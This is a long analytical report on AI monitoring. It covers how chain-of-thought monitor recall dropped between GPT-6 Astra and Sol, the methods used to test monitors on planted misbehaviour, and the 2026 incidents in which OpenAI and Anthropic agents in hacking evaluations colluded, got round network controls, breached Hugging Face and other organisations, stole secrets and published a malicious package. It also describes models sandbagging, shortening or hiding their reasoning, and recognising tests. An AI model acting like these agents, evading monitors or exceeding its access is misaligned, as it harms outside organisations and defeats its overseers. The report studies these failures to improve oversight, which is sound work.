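| Recall of a chain-of-thought monitor when the model has instructions to underperform secretly (OpenAI) | nearly 100% | below 11% |

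The first two rows matter because a model that can control what it writes in its reasoning can also leave things out. The third row shows that Astra can do more without writing any reasoning, which leaves the monitor less to read. AISI cautions that this result may be too high if the maths problems were in Astra's training data.

The last row shows most directly how evidence from an earlier model can fail to carry over. Suppose a developer had tested its monitor on 299 such cases with Sol, and the monitor had caught them all. By the zero-failure bound, the developer could claim a recall above 99% with 95% confidence. The same monitor would miss about nine in ten such cases with Astra.

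However, this was a planted test, and OpenAI had told the model to hide what it was doing. In another test, OpenAI told Astra to attack an off-limits target planted in the test environment. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught every successful attack. When OpenAI added a message saying that such a monitor was present, without asking Astra to evade it, the monitor caught a substantially smaller share of successful attacks. Some of those attacks contained no written reasoning.

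### Which evidence survived the change?

A monitor that could see Astra's actions as well as its reasoning still caught every successful attack on the planted target. A similar monitor caught nearly all attempts to sabotage a copy of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside text about something else. So evidence about conspicuous acts seems to have carried over better than evidence about what a model reveals in its reasoning.

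Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect because it looks like an honest mistake. On a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, the first stage of OpenAI's regular monitoring caught almost no underperformance by either model, so there was little earlier evidence of success to carry over. On a coding test, the same stage caught 2.1% of cases in which Astra had been instructed to avoid detection.

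In the tests without instructions to evade, most of the gap came from shorter reasoning. Astra tends to write little or no reasoning, so it often leaves out information the monitor needs. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of equal and greater length, much of the gap closed, though two tests still showed a clear decline. The monitor may therefore be less effective for customers who set Astra to reason briefly.

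OpenAI doesn't know what caused the change. It is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or punish what Astra wrote in its reasoning, and it has largely ruled out changes to the model's architecture. Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, when a model learns by trial and reward. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that much of the discussion about the release concerned whether OpenAI's training had made its models harder to monitor.

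This weakens the argument that two models from the same developer are similar because they share much of their training. Engineers at Millstone could compare two circuit diagrams and explain why a change to a card could not affect its speed. OpenAI could not have used a comparable analysis to predict that another round of training would leave its monitor with less to read.

### Does half as many flags mean half as much misbehaviour?

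OpenAI's main argument for releasing Astra despite this decline is that Astra misbehaves less than Sol. As one piece of evidence, OpenAI simulated work inside the company. It took 54,218 past tasks given to its coding agent, kept the earlier conversation in each one fixed and had both models produce the next turn. A monitor then raised 73 serious flags for misbehaviour by Sol and 34 for misbehaviour by Astra, a reduction of 53%.

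This is a good way to use old records, because it exposes the new model to realistic conditions before release. But we can compare the flag counts only if the monitor has the same recall for both models, meaning it catches the same share of each model's misbehaviour. OpenAI writes that it identified misbehaviour in this test by judging the chain of thought, the part of Astra's output that had become less informative. If the monitor's recall on Astra were about 47% (34/73) of its recall on Sol, both models would have misbehaved equally often.

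Such a large drop is unlikely for serious flags, which involve visible acts such as deleting data or disabling a monitor. Other tests, which look more directly at what the models did, also support OpenAI's conclusion. In simulated office work, Astra caused unintended harm such as data leaks or unauthorised payments in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for Sol. When nobody told the models to attack the planted target, Sol made substantial attacks in 55.4% of the hardest cases and Astra made none. Astra probably misbehaves less, but the 53% figure may overstate the improvement.

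The past tasks may also be easier than future ones, because staff chose them for earlier models and may give a more capable model longer tasks and wider access.

### Are smaller models safer?

The EU rule uses lower benchmark scores as one sign that a new model is no more dangerous than its reference. Lower ability does limit the harm a model can do, but it needn't make the model behave better. The same office-work test included two other models from Sol's family, Terra and Luna. Luna scored below Sol on all four versions of OpenAI's health benchmark:

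| Model | Main health benchmark | Unintended harm in office work | With rules on when to ask the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 57.7 | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7 | 19.7% | 7.2% |

Luna did slightly worse than Sol without the extra rules and slightly better with them. Terra did best in both conditions. The differences between Luna and Sol are small and may be due to chance, but they don't suggest that less capable models in a family reliably behave better. The health benchmark is a proxy for general ability here, but a provider using the EU rule would have to choose tests relevant to the risk. Even well-chosen ability tests can't measure how often a model will exceed its instructions, so the Code's separate condition on known differences has to cover that.

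### The case for reusing evidence

Repeating every test for every model would be slow. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 working days (about four weeks) for most risks and methods, including time to design and analyse the tests. OpenAI updated Astra's system card 19 calendar days after Astra's release to cover GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and again a week later to cover a set of Astra-powered agents. Teams can work in parallel, but skilled evaluators are scarce.

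Outside evaluators may have very little time even for a flagship model. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had three days with Astra, and AISI could not complete its tests of how well monitors detect misbehaviour when Astra works as an agent. A developer that can justify fewer tests on a minor variant can use the time saved to test its most capable model. Samwald and colleagues similarly write that providers need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate.

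Reusing tests also helps developers notice changes from one model to the next, which they might miss if they invented new tests for every release. OpenAI could see the decline in monitorability because it ran the same kinds of tests on Astra and its predecessors.

### When models recognise a test

Old tests become less useful if new models recognise them more often. In 41.1% of cases in Apollo's tests, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated, compared with 27.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence about its alignment, given this awareness and the short testing period.

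OpenAI's simulation of past coding work had a similar problem, though on a smaller scale. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records. OpenAI repeated the comparison on only the tasks where neither model showed this awareness, and Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That is reassuring, but the second comparison can only exclude cases in which a model wrote down its suspicion. A model that writes less of its reasoning may also mention fewer suspicions.

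Results can change with small details of the setting even when the model stays the same. AISI placed Astra in simulated cyber-security exercises where it could attack targets outside its assignment. It attacked such targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly forbade it. Using the rate from one wording to estimate the rate for the other would have given an error of a factor of about 30.

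### How the EU conditions compare with engineering practice

Engineers also accept evidence from similar or earlier systems, but they usually require closer checks of what has changed:

| | EU Code | Engineering practice |
|---|---|---|
| Older system | May qualify simply because it was on the market before July 2025, if the other conditions hold | Its service record must come from one specific configuration, with effective reporting of failures |
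| Differences | No known difference may foreseeably raise the risk materially | For existing aviation software, the applicant identifies every change and analyses its effect |
| New system | Light-weight benchmarks, with minor increases allowed | Millstone has to measure a new pressure sensor's response time before using it |

The most important difference is the word "known", because a developer that never tests whether a monitor can read its new model won't know of any decline. Suppose a new model has the same benchmark scores as its predecessor but writes down as little of its reasoning as Astra does. It would meet the benchmark condition, and the condition on known differences would rule it out only if someone had measured the change or had another reason to suspect it.

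OpenAI did measure it, and says it will not accept further decline beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations. The system card gives no figure for this limit, so nobody outside the company can tell how close Astra already is to it.

A developer can check for a large drop in a monitor's performance without repeating the whole assessment. In the example at the start of this section, replacing the model raised the share of cases the monitor missed from 10.5% to 32.5%. Suppose the developer tries the monitor on 20 representative cases from the new model and stops relying on the old result if the monitor misses five or more. If the miss rate is still 10.5%, there is about a 5% chance of a false alarm. If it has risen to 32.5%, the check has about an 83% chance of detecting the change.

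## Do AI monitors that catch planted misbehaviour catch the real thing?

A developer that has 20 representative cases from a new model can easily test a monitor on them, but those cases are hard to collect. In OpenAI's replay of past coding tasks, the monitor raised 34 serious flags for GPT-6 Astra in 54,218 tasks. At that rate, a developer would need about 32,000 tasks to collect 20 cases, and the monitor would already have caught all 20. The cases it missed look like ordinary work, and nobody has labelled them.

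Developers therefore plant misbehaviour by writing a transcript in which an AI agent steals data, instructing a model to sabotage its own task, or training a model to misbehave on cue. They then know which transcripts should raise an alarm and can count those that don't. To estimate recall from real incidents, developers would need a way to find them without the monitor, and few have one.

### Is the alarm connected?

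A planted case can show that the alert path works, meaning that software logs the agent's actions and passes them to the monitor, and that an alert reaches a person who acts on it. It can also show that the monitor recognises a certain kind of misbehaviour. The two purposes call for different cases. A case that tests the alert path should be so blatant that any working monitor would catch it, so that a missing alert means something is broken. If a subtle case goes unreported, nobody can tell whether the monitor misjudged it or never received it.

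Antivirus companies have long used the EICAR test file, a short, harmless file that they have agreed their programs should treat as a virus. If the file sets off an alarm, the program is running and can report what it finds. The alarm doesn't show whether the program can recognise a new virus.

Test results for the alert path carry over well to real cases, because real alerts go through the same logs, queues and staff. But the planted case has to enter where real activity does. Pasting a transcript straight into the monitor skips the logging, much as the tests at Fermi skipped the wires between two segments. Somebody also has to notice if the expected alert doesn't arrive, as with the procedural links in a nuclear plant.

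The formula for the probability of failure on demand applies to this machinery. Suppose the alert path fails silently once every two years on average. If the company tests it with a blatant case every month, the path is out of action about 2% of the time. This falls to 0.5% with weekly tests and rises to 21% with yearly ones. With yearly tests, a monitor that recognises 95% of misbehaviour would catch only about 75% of it.

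*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a fault of this kind. A language model used as a monitor wrote out its reasoning by default before giving a suspicion score. The reasoning used up the space allowed for the answer before the monitor reached the score, so the software recorded the lowest level of suspicion. With these settings, a harmful transcript was no more likely than a harmless one to get the higher score. When the reasoning was switched off, the same monitor ranked the harmful transcript higher about 97% of the time. The fault could be detected without labelled cases, because the monitor produced only 10 different scores instead of 303.

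The last step is often review by a person, and drills can give a misleading picture of how reviewers respond. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. A drill in which half of the alerts are genuine will probably overstate how well reviewers do on an ordinary day, when nearly all alerts are false.

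### Collected and synthesised mistakes

Whether a monitor will catch real misbehaviour depends on how closely the planted cases resemble it. One way to check the resemblance is to compare cases researchers constructed with cases that arose without their help.

*When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for computer-use agents, AI systems that operate a computer by clicking and typing. Three people independently labelled the 2,264 actions in its test set. They labelled 1,000 as misaligned because the agent followed an attacker's instructions, caused harm by mistake, or did something unrelated to the task.

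Agents seldom cause harm by mistake, so examples were scarce. The researchers ran several agents on existing security tests and found 158 misaligned actions that no attacker had caused. About a sixth of these were harmful, so the researchers synthesised more harmful examples. In one, an agent had to extract the subtitles from a video. The researchers used a language model to pick "delete file" from a list of 13 kinds of harm and to generate a reason for it, which was that the agent might delete the original video afterwards to tidy up. They then had an agent delete the video as a separate task, inserted the delete command into the first run, and replayed the whole run so that the file was actually deleted.

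Their monitor, DeAction, reads the agent's actions and screenshots but not its reasoning. It caught 66.5% of the 158 collected actions and 72.5% of the roughly 280 synthesised ones.

These samples are too small to show that synthesised mistakes are easier to catch. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +15 percentage points, and it should be wider because actions from the same run are not independent. The mix of mistakes also differed. About two thirds of the synthesised actions were harmful, compared with a sixth of the collected ones, and DeAction caught more of the harmful actions (74%) than of the irrelevant ones (68%). If its recall depended only on the type of action, this difference in mix would produce a gap of about three points, half the observed gap.

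The comparison makes it less likely that the synthesised cases were trivially easy, because DeAction missed more than a quarter of them. But it can't show how the monitor would do in deployment, because the collected actions come from security tests in which an attack had succeeded, and the others were synthesised.

Misbehaviour is also unrealistically common in the test set, where 44% of actions were misaligned. With the most precise of the four language models tested, DeAction caught 76.8% of misaligned actions, and 89.9% of its flags were correct. Together, these figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 6.8% of harmless actions. If only one action in a thousand were misaligned, 100,000 actions would produce about 77 correct flags and 6,800 false ones, so roughly one flag in 90 would be correct. Reviewers would then be searching for rare targets, the kind of search in which Wolfe's volunteers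 did worst. Pramod and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting recall at a fixed rate of false alarms, a measure that does not depend on how common misbehaviour is.

### What a small drop in recall does

A gap of six points sounds minor, and for a mediocre monitor it is. If r is the recall in the test and s the recall in deployment, the number of missed cases grows by a factor of (1 − s)/(1 − r). The next table applies a six-point drop to four monitors that each face 1,000 real cases:

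| Recall in the test | Recall in deployment | Misses the test predicts | Actual misses | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72.5% | 66.5% | 275 | 335 | 1.2 times |
| 90% | 84% | 100 | 160 | 1.6 times |
| 95% | 89% | 50 | 110 | 2.2 times |
| 99% | 93% | 10 | 70 | 7 times |

All four monitors miss 60 more cases than expected. But a developer who relied on the 99% figure, for example to give an agent more access, would underestimate the monitor's misses by a factor of seven. Whether the planted cases were realistic therefore matters more for monitors with better test results.

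Even if every planted case is realistic, recall can be lower in real use than in testing because the mix of cases may differ. DeAction caught about 90% of the actions that followed an attacker's instructions. Such actions make up 56% of the misaligned actions in the test set, which raises overall recall to about 81%. If a company's agents never met an attacker and their misaligned actions had the same mix as the 158 collected ones, the same monitor would have a recall of about 69%. It would miss 313 in 1,000 misaligned actions instead of 186. Most of the extra misses would be irrelevant actions, which waste time but do no direct harm, so the drop is less alarming than it looks. A company that cares mainly about harm should calculate recall for harmful cases separately.

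### Practising on synthetic transcripts

Developers also use planted cases to improve a monitor by trying different instructions and keeping those that work best. The monitor may then become good at spotting synthetic transcripts in particular.

In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) tuned monitors on 2,000 synthetic transcripts, in which language models made up both the agent's actions and the computer's responses. They then tested the monitors on 7,500 transcripts of agents that ran real code in isolated environments. In half of these transcripts, the agent had received a secret harmful task, such as installing a hidden administrator account, and had carried it out.

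Improvements made using the synthetic transcripts carried over to the realistic ones, where instructions chosen in a simple comparison of candidates worked better than the basic instructions. A much heavier automated search for better instructions gave no further improvement on the realistic transcripts and led to overfitting, meaning that the monitor adapted to peculiarities of the synthetic transcripts. A developer who watched only the synthetic score could have mistaken this for progress. Developers can guard against this by holding back test cases from a different source and ending the tuning when the score on those cases stops rising.

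Even the realistic transcripts differ from spontaneous misbehaviour in two ways. The agents misbehaved because they were told to, and Storf and colleagues acknowledge that real scheming may look different. The researchers also left out the runs in which an agent received a harmful task but didn't complete it, which made up about 49% of all runs with such a task. A deployed monitor would have to deal with failed and half-finished attempts too.

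### What did the monitor react to?

A monitor can catch a planted case for the wrong reason, for example because harmful transcripts in the test have a different style from harmless ones. This is a particular concern when one model writes them all.

The benchmark by Pramod and colleagues has this weakness. Its roughly 6,200 transcripts cover two kinds of misuse. In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. In a prompt injection attack, the harmful instruction is hidden in something the agent reads, such as an email. The researchers took the users' requests and the injected instructions from existing datasets, but a single model, Gemma 4, wrote the agent's replies and made up the tool outputs. For the decomposition transcripts, Gemma also had access to the attacker's overall goal, so the replies could contain hints that a real agent's would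 not.

The researchers checked for this in several ways:

- **Other monitors.** They ran their main monitor designs on up to nine models besides Gemma. The design that judges the agent's latest action in the light of the whole conversation ranked a decomposition attack above a harmless transcript 90% to 97% of the time, depending on the model. Gemma, at 95%, had no special advantage in reading its own writing.
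- **Hiding the goal.** Gemma rewrote 50 harmful transcripts without seeing the attacker's goal. A monitor that had flagged 42 of the originals flagged 40 of the new versions. In 34 of those 40, the first flag came on a user's message, which was identical in both versions.
- **Masking text.** In another test on 50 transcripts, they masked the user's stated intent, and the monitor's recall went from 70% to 72%. When they also masked the agent's comments on what it was doing, recall rose to 84%.
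- **Known effects.** Earlier studies had found that a monitor detects decomposition attacks better if it reads the whole conversation instead of one message at a time. This held for all nine models that ran both versions.

I would put most weight on the second check because it changes how Gemma wrote the transcripts. The first changes only which model reads them, so it can't rule out hints that any model can pick up. With 50 transcripts, though, a ten-percentage-point drop in recall could easily go unnoticed, and the researchers concede that other clues may remain.

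The researchers' harmless transcripts were just as informative as the harmful ones. In the prompt injection part, every transcript contains the malicious instruction, but in the harmless ones the agent ignores it. A monitor that judged the conversation as a whole ranked the harmful transcript higher only 52% of the time, barely better than chance. When the researchers instructed it to judge the agent's action instead, this rose to 98.5%. If the harmless transcripts had contained no malicious instructions, the first monitor might have looked excellent, since it would only have had to detect the instruction.

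They also cut off harmful decomposition transcripts at the agent's first harmful action and put a refusal in its place. An ideal monitor would not flag these transcripts. On most models, the monitors that judge actions still flagged 28% to 48% of them, at a setting that flagged at most 10% of ordinary harmless transcripts. Part of what looks like recognition of harmful actions is therefore a reaction to a suspicious conversation. The monitor would not have that cue against a real attacker who avoids suspicious topics.

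A monitor also needs to flag misbehaviour at a useful time. Pramod and colleagues counted a flag as well timed only if it came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attack. The action-judging monitor flagged 94% of decomposition attacks, but only 43% at the right time. Nearly all the other flags came too early, often while the agent was still preparing, which is a milder fault than missing the attack. The 43% also depended on choosing the alarm threshold using the test results. When the researchers set the threshold on a separate sample of harmless transcripts, as a company would have to before deployment, well-timed flags fell to 21% and false alarms rose to 13%.

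### When the model notices the insertion

Some tests depend on the model reacting to planted misbehaviour. For example, the tester inserts a message in which the model appears to have started sabotaging a project, then lets the model continue. Such tests assume that the model mistakes the inserted text for its own.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested how often models can tell inserted text, which they call a prefill, from their own. To keep harmful content from affecting the results, they used harmless questions of taste, such as whether the model prefers independent or blockbuster games. They kept only questions that the model answered the same way in all seven wordings, then inserted text that argued for the opposite answer.

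When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where the researchers had put them, and never disowned its own text. When asked in the most effective way, it recognised 95% of insertions in its reasoning. The model could also react to an insertion without reporting it. After an insertion in its reasoning, it returned to its own preference in 25% of cases while still claiming to have written the inserted text. A tester therefore can't rule out the problem by asking the model whether it noticed.

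In tests where earlier messages described serious misbehaviour, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned the inserted messages in 88% of cases. This figure has no control, because the researchers had no examples of serious misbehaviour that the model had produced itself. The missing control matters because, on coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned even most of its own successful work.

A model that recognises inserted misbehaviour as somebody else's can bias a test in two ways. First, the model can look safer than it is. Suppose it continues 20% of the misbehaviour that it takes for its own and none that it recognises as somebody else's. If it recognises half of the insertions, the test will show a rate of 10%, which is half the true rate. Second, the monitor may have an easier job than it would in deployment, because a model that objects to an inserted message draws attention to it, whereas a model that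 had really begun to sabotage the project might continue without objecting.

Sometimes a technical accident reveals that a message was planted. Testing software had added hidden tags to messages from GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a sign that the messages weren't its own. Removing the tags changed the results substantially. Testers can prevent this by comparing the raw text of planted and genuine messages before the test.

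DeAction's synthesised cases avoid the problem because no agent has to continue from the inserted action. But the agent's later steps mostly come from the original run, so they don't show how an agent behaves after deleting a file by mistake.

### Models with a known flaw

A tester can also train a model to have a flaw and let it misbehave on its own. The tester then doesn't have to insert any text, but still knows when the misbehaviour will occur.

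In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic described models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Later that year, other Anthropic researchers showed that a simple detector could use such a model's internal activity to tell almost perfectly whether it was about to misbehave. They cautioned that the training might have made the flaw unusually easy to spot inside the model, and that a flaw that arose naturally might not stand out in the same way.

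Another test kept the flaw secret from the people looking for it. Samuel Marks and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find the flaw. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its internals or training data, did not. This secrecy is worth copying when testing a monitor, because a developer who knows that the flaw depends on the year 2024 can easily build a monitor that finds it, and learns little from the result.

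A flawed model can produce thousands of transcripts, but they all come from one flaw. If a monitor catches ten out of ten different flaws, the zero-failure bound supports only the claim that it would catch more than 74% of flaws of that sort. Running each flawed model a thousand times would measure the monitor's recall on those ten flaws very precisely, but it would not raise the 74% bound.

### Replaying real conversations

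Using real conversations partly solves the problem of realism. In December 2025, before the replay of coding tasks for Astra, OpenAI researchers described a similar replay of past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Among other things, it revealed a behaviour that nobody had planned a test for. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while giving the user the impression that it had searched for information.

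The replayed conversations are especially useful for measuring false alarms. Almost all of them are harmless, so the share that a monitor flags is close to its false alarm rate on real traffic, which no synthetic collection can provide. They are less useful for measuring recall, because they contain so little misbehaviour. If one kind of misbehaviour never occurs in 54,218 replayed tasks, its rate could still be as high as one in 18,000. A developer can make up for this by adding planted cases to the replayed ones, so that the monitor has to find them against a realistic background.

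Replays also contain inserted text, because an older model wrote the earlier answers. Wang and colleagues found that a model's ability to recognise such text depended heavily on the type of conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 was good at telling whether it had written the earlier steps of a coding task but close to chance in ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. A developer therefore has to test for recognition separately in each setting it replays.

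After release, the developer can compare the forecast from the replay with what the monitor finds in deployment. If the two agree, the replayed conversations were probably representative, but the monitor's recall remains unknown because the same monitor was used for both counts.

If the monitor finds fewer cases than predicted, people can check whether the model really behaves better by reading conversations without seeing the monitor's verdict, starting with the types of task with the highest predicted rates. For example, if the replay put the rate at one in 50 for a type of task, 300 real conversations of that type should contain about six cases. If careful readers found none, the model would almost certainly be behaving better than predicted, because there would be only about a 0.2% chance of that result if the forecast were right.

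## What did the AI incidents of 2026 show about monitoring?

During tests in 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the computer systems of other organisations. Nobody had planted this misbehaviour, so each break-in was a real test of the companies' monitors. Most public information about how the monitors performed comes from the companies themselves.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

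The largest incident began with ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent must exploit a weakness in a piece of software and retrieve hidden data. The agents worked in isolated virtual computers, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the most its models could do. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models.

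Agents that were stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal server that supplied them with software packages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of the company's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

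### Warnings before the breach

Agents had been misusing the package server for about two months. They left the first message there on 12 May. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages and found cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't say whether a monitor had alerted the team or whom the team told.

On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the server. The next day, a cybersecurity monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and worked out that its agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not have to stop. The alert was correct and the responders largely understood it, but the agents kept their access for another week.

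OpenAI doesn't explain this advice. A likely reason is that scanning a network is normal in a hacking test, so the alert had an obvious innocent explanation. To judge such an alert, responders need to know which systems the agent is allowed to attack.

Late on 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the server, which led to another alert. This time responders found that agents had taken over the server. The responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, agents had internet access again and a new message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not known about the old message board or understood why it mattered, although the team in May and the responders in June had both seen it.

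Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but used "should have" in a shorter account published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

Stopping the run on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, might not have prevented it. The attack came from agents in later runs, some of which used a model trained while the message board existed. OpenAI would also have had to find out why its agents were communicating and close the other routes they could use.

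### Who noticed the breach?

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and disclosed it on 16 July, five days after the agents first obtained data from its production machines. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

OpenAI mentions no alert from its own monitors between 8 and 18 July. On 9 July its network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then found a way round them. OpenAI doesn't say whether the blocked attempt raised an alarm. If a control blocks an attempt without alerting anyone, a persistent agent can keep trying until one succeeds.

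At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, the cybersecurity tool flagged unusual use of credentials linked to the package server, and this alert finally started the response. By then, agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI describes that attack as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face breach, so the alert was for a different attack.

During the investigation, responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored outside the company. On 20 July they contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights that Hugging Face had already revoked them, and that this was how OpenAI learned its agents were responsible. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement the following day.

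OpenAI would probably have made the connection even if Hugging Face had noticed nothing, because the stolen credentials were in the files. But OpenAI looked at those files only because its agents later attacked OpenAI itself. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, none of the alerts OpenAI describes would have led anyone to the breach.

The alert on 19 July didn't stop the agents at once either. They stayed active for nearly five hours after it, whereas the engineers at Millstone argued about milliseconds in a sensor's response time. By 14:43 the agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys, and at 16:48 one of them created a new administrator account. OpenAI began stopping the tests that day and removed the agents' accounts early on 20 July.

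### The monitor that was not running

Before the incident, OpenAI had monitors that read a model's chain of thought in many of its training runs for frontier models and most of its internal use of coding agents. OpenAI acknowledges that the monitors did not run on the tests in which the incident took place.

Developers have a good reason to switch off some safeguards when they test dangerous abilities. If a classifier blocks every attempt at hacking, they can't measure how well the model hacks. But a monitor that only raises an alarm doesn't interfere with the measurement unless the model changes its behaviour because of it. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring in all training and tests where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra-class models, it also requires this monitoring whenever they use tools outside training and tests.

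OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have caught the relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. There are three reasons to be careful with this claim:

- As with the replay of the agents' activity mentioned earlier, OpenAI had already used the incident to improve its monitor.
- Nobody outside the company has checked the claim. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, notes that the effectiveness of safeguards was outside the scope of the investigation, which he carried out with two METR staff members.
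- A page to the security team would have helped only if the team had stopped the agents. On 27 June, responders received an alert, found its cause and let the run continue.

OpenAI has tried to fix the last problem by requiring responders to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule, the scanning on 27 June should have led to a pause if OpenAI had put it in the most severe category, because the alarm was real. On 19 July, a page at the time of the alert would have led to a pause at about 12:35, before the agents read the secrets.

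The rule will work only if false alarms are rare. METR reports that the experiments that began on 8 July launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 30,000 agents and the monitor raised a false alarm for one in every thousand, staff would get 30 false pages, each with a 30-minute deadline. People in that position soon learn to dismiss alarms quickly. OpenAI has not given a false alarm rate for the new system in either account.

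It is also unclear what the monitors did during training. OpenAI later found that cheating and serious forms of unauthorised communication had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. Training rewarded some of this behaviour and so reinforced it. OpenAI doesn't say whether this run was among those it monitored at the time. If it was, either the monitor missed the trend or nobody acted on it.

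### Anthropic's three breaches

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. It went through 141,006 runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

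The agents could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the environment, had left the connection open. Anthropic had told the agents that they were in a simulation without internet access. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application.

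Anthropic had run these tests without its usual classifiers and monitoring. The earliest incidents date from April, and Anthropic had identified all three by 24 July, so the longest delay was between 12 and 16 weeks. The two organisations Anthropic had reached before it published its account had not noticed anything.

Anthropic found the evidence within a day or so of starting to look, and the delay arose because nobody had looked earlier. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that the system it was attacking was real. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be a real attack if this was the real internet, then concluded that it wasn't. A monitor that read the reasoning would probably have flagged most of these runs. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour, but it describes no test of this.

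Like a regular functional test, a weekly search of old records would find an incident after half a week on average, provided the search recognises it. Half a week would have been too late for the malicious package, which was online for only about an hour. Anthropic also doesn't estimate how many incidents its search may have missed.

That package also provides the one clear example of an automatic system acting in time to limit the damage. PyPI, the public registry where Claude had published the package, automatically detected and removed it. This protected everyone who would have downloaded it later, but it didn't lead Anthropic to the run. But when a security company's automatic scanner installed the package to look for malware, Claude's code stole the company's credentials from the scanner.

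Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July. It plans to expand its continuous monitoring of test transcripts and to check its suppliers more rigorously. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also mentions a temporary halt in training.

### The incidents side by side

"Not stated" in the table means that the company gives no answer in its published account.

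| Incident | Monitoring in place | Alarm | First noticed by | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May: OpenAI agents exchange messages and reach the internet | Not stated | Not stated | A team at OpenAI, at about the same time | Not stated |
| 26 June: agents take over the package server | Cybersecurity tool | Yes, after a day, for related scanning | The tool | Staff let the run continue |
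| 4 July: the server crashes | Monitoring systems, type not stated | Yes, on 5 July | The monitoring systems | OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July: breach of Hugging Face | No chain-of-thought monitor; cybersecurity tool presumably running | None mentioned | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI made the link on 20 July | Chain-of-thought monitoring became compulsory for such tests |
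| 19 July: attack on OpenAI's research systems | Cybersecurity tool | Yes | The tool | OpenAI stopped the tests, but agents were active for nearly five more hours |
| From April: Anthropic's three breaches | Usual classifiers and monitoring switched off | None | Anthropic, in a search of old records in July | Anthropic stopped its hacking tests and planned continuous monitoring |

### Absent, missed or not acted on

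A monitor can fail to stop an incident in three ways. It may not be running where the incident happens, it may run and miss the incident, or it may raise an alarm that nobody acts on in time. Let c be the share of incidents that happen where a monitor is running, r the share of those that it flags, and a the share of flagged incidents that staff then stop in time. The share of all incidents stopped is

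c × r × a

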